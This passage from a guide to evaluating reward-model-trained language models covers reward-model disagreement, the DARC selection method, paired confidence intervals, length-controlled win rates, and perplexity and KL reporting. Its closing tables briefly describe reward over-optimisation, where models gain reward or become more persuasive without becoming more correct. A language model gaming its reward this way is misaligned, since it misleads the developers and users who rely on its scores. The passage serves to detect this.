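| Rankings compared | Answer pairs ranked in opposite order | Prompts with the same top answer |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | 40.3% | 19.7% |
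| UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Two random rankings | 50% | 10% |

With best-of-10 sampling, switching from UltraRM to Skywork-Qwen would therefore change the chosen answer for about 80% of prompts. Some of these changes won't matter, since ten answers from one model can be almost equally good.

Following one reward model closely can also make answers worse according to another judge. The same paper tested ARGS, which adds the reward to each possible next token's score, at several strengths. At the higher strengths, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the answers at least as good as the starting model's. Capping the reward for any one token lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's ratings.

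Luo and colleagues compared ten reward models two at a time and took the ten answer pairs on which each two models disagreed most, which gave 450 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched Claude's choice in 91.6% of its cases and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in only 24.9%, although the second model had scored much higher on RewardBench 2.

The figure of 24.9% means that, according to one judge, this model was wrong in about three-quarters of its biggest disagreements with other reward models. It doesn't mean that the model misranks three-quarters of ordinary answer pairs. If two reward models favour opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so agreement must average 50% over all the models. The ten published figures average 49.9%.

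People disagree with each other too, and an answer with a high average rating may be one that some people dislike. *DARC* describes a way to avoid such answers. One version finds the candidates with nearly the highest score, after an adjustment that counts low ratings more heavily, and returns the one whose ratings vary least. One group of raters supplied the ratings for choosing answers, and a separate group evaluated the chosen ones:

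| Language model | How the answer was chosen | Average human rating | Average on the worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Best-of-N | 7.56 | 6.73 |
| Original | *DARC* | 8.08 | 7.62 |
| Trained with a form of direct preference optimisation | Best-of-N | 8.17 | 7.20 |
| Trained with a form of direct preference optimisation | *DARC* | 8.15 | 7.60 |

For the trained model, the two methods have almost the same average, but *DARC* does clearly better on the worst prompts. Models A and C differ in the same way, but by more.

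Collecting several people's ratings for every answer is expensive, so *DARC* also tests a cheaper signal, which is how much a reward model's score changes when software rewrites the answer in the same style. The size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement among people, or 0.41 after adjusting for the average reward and answer length. This signal could help developers decide which answers to show to several people, but it can't replace their ratings.

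### What to report

The steps below cover the reward score, then independent judgements of quality, then other ways the model may have changed.

Both models should answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and the prompts shouldn't come from the training data. It also helps to have the starting model answer every prompt twice and compare the two sets of answers. The true difference between them is zero, so any measured difference is due to chance. This comparison also gives a baseline for the worst tenth of prompts, because chance alone will make the second set look worse on some of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a test of this kind.

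**Paired differences with intervals.** *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting the two models' scores prompt by prompt and calculating the uncertainty from these differences. Haque and colleagues' largest gain was 1.355 points over 200 prompts. Its 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 2.10 if the two models' scores are treated as independent, but would narrow to 0.82 to 1.89 if the scores had a correlation of 0.5 across prompts.

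Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, it simplifies to

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With $s$ at 3.85, the value for a correlation of 0.5 in Haque's run, detecting a gain of 0.5 takes about 470 prompts and detecting a gain of 0.25 takes about 1,900.

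Sampling several answers per prompt reduces noise, but the answers don't count as separate prompts, so their scores should be averaged for each prompt before calculating the confidence interval. Miller found that treating related questions as independent made the standard error on one reading test a third of its correct size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that a 2026 study by Messing found standard errors 40–60% too small in typical evaluations.

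*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that computes the paired difference, its interval and a significance test from a table of results for each question. In a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. These intervals do not include the variation between training runs.

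Developers can also use the paired differences to report results by prompt type and for the worst tenth. They should decide which prompts are hard before they see the results. If they define hard prompts as those where the starting model happened to score badly, some will appear to improve by chance.

A report should also include the average score from a held-out reward model, one trained on different preference data and, if possible, from a different base model. Only the direction and statistical significance of the gain can be compared between this model and the reward model used in training.

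**A win rate with length controlled.** Raters or a language model compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. To control for length, developers can fit the log-odds of winning as a linear function of the difference in length, then use the fit to estimate the win rate when the difference is zero. Suppose the aligned model wins 65% of comparisons, its answers are always 100 words longer, and an extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the log-odds. The win rate at equal length is then about 55%. Both win rates belong in the report, because some of the extra words may be useful.

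Human judgement is usually the largest expense. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of people's time and paid $3 for each correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for each wrong one. 500 judgements would cost between $750 and $1,500 at those rates and take up to 25 hours. Using a language model as the judge is much cheaper, but it has its own biases, so developers should check a sample of its verdicts against people's.

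The report should give the **KL divergence** of the aligned model from the starting model, per answer and per token, and the average answer length. Readers can then see whether a higher reward came from a better method or from moving further from the starting model.

Developers should report each perplexity figure with its type, the text and the model that scored the text, for example "output perplexity, median over 1,000 answers to held-out prompts, scored by OLMo2-13B". For reference-text perplexity, they should also say whether they used the chat template, and give the figure per word or per byte when comparing models with different tokenisers.

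Jiang and colleagues' method also works for measuring variety across repeated samples, with the starting model as the baseline. Their 50 answers per prompt form 1,225 pairs. Ten answers form only 45 pairs, but that may be enough to detect a large change when averaged over 100 prompts.

**Task accuracy.** Some questions should have answers that software or an expert can check. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest including questions that resemble real use, such as questions in which the user is upset or states a wrong belief.

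| Item | Main cost | When developers can leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, paired intervals | Almost nothing beyond generating the answers | Never |
| Held-out reward model | Scoring each answer once more | Only if people judge a large sample |
| Win rate | Raters' time, or fees for a language model judge | Early experiments that nobody will publish or release |
| KL divergence | Running both models on the answers | When the probabilities of either model are unavailable |
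| Reference-text perplexity | Running both models on a fixed text | When only the quality of the answers matters |
| Output perplexity | Running the scorer on the answers | When people read a good sample of the answers |
| Self-perplexity | Running each model on its own answers | Usually, if the report includes variety |
| Variety | Generating 10–50 answers per prompt | Tasks with one right answer |
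| Task accuracy | Finding or writing checkable questions | Tasks with no checkable answers, such as poetry |

If the budget covers only four measures, the best choices are usually paired differences on the same prompts, scores from a held-out reward model, a length-controlled win rate and task accuracy. The other measures mostly help explain a result.

### When the measures disagree

No fixed threshold separates a moderate rise in perplexity from a sharp one. Pythia-410M's rise from 6.5 to 7.3 was moderate, while OPT-1.3B's average perplexity of more than 2,300 indicated broken text.

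| Result | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward up, reference-text perplexity moderately up | The model has moved away from its starting point, as training for reward normally makes it do; or it now expects chat formatting | Measure perplexity with and without the chat template, then check task accuracy |
| Reward up, output perplexity sharply up | Some answers are gibberish or in the wrong language; or the answers are good but unusual | Compare the median with the mean, read the answers with the highest perplexity, and try a second scorer |
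| Reward up, output perplexity sharply down | Repetition, stock phrases or similar refusals; or clearer writing | Count distinct word pairs, measure variety across samples, and read the answers with the lowest perplexity |
| Reward up, ROUGE down | The answers are better than the references or use different words; or they leave out content or have changed in length | Have people compare the answers with the references, and check length and missing facts |
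| Training reward up, held-out reward flat | Over-optimisation; or the held-out reward model doesn't detect the improvement | Have people judge the prompts where the two reward models disagree most, and score earlier versions of the model |
| Reward and win rate up, task accuracy flat or down | The answers have become more persuasive, warmer or longer without being more correct | Give raters more time and the correct answers, and calculate the win rate at equal length |
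| Average reward up, worst tenth down | The model fails badly on a few types of prompt; or the difference is noise | Compare with two sets of answers from the starting model, then generate new answers to the worst prompts |
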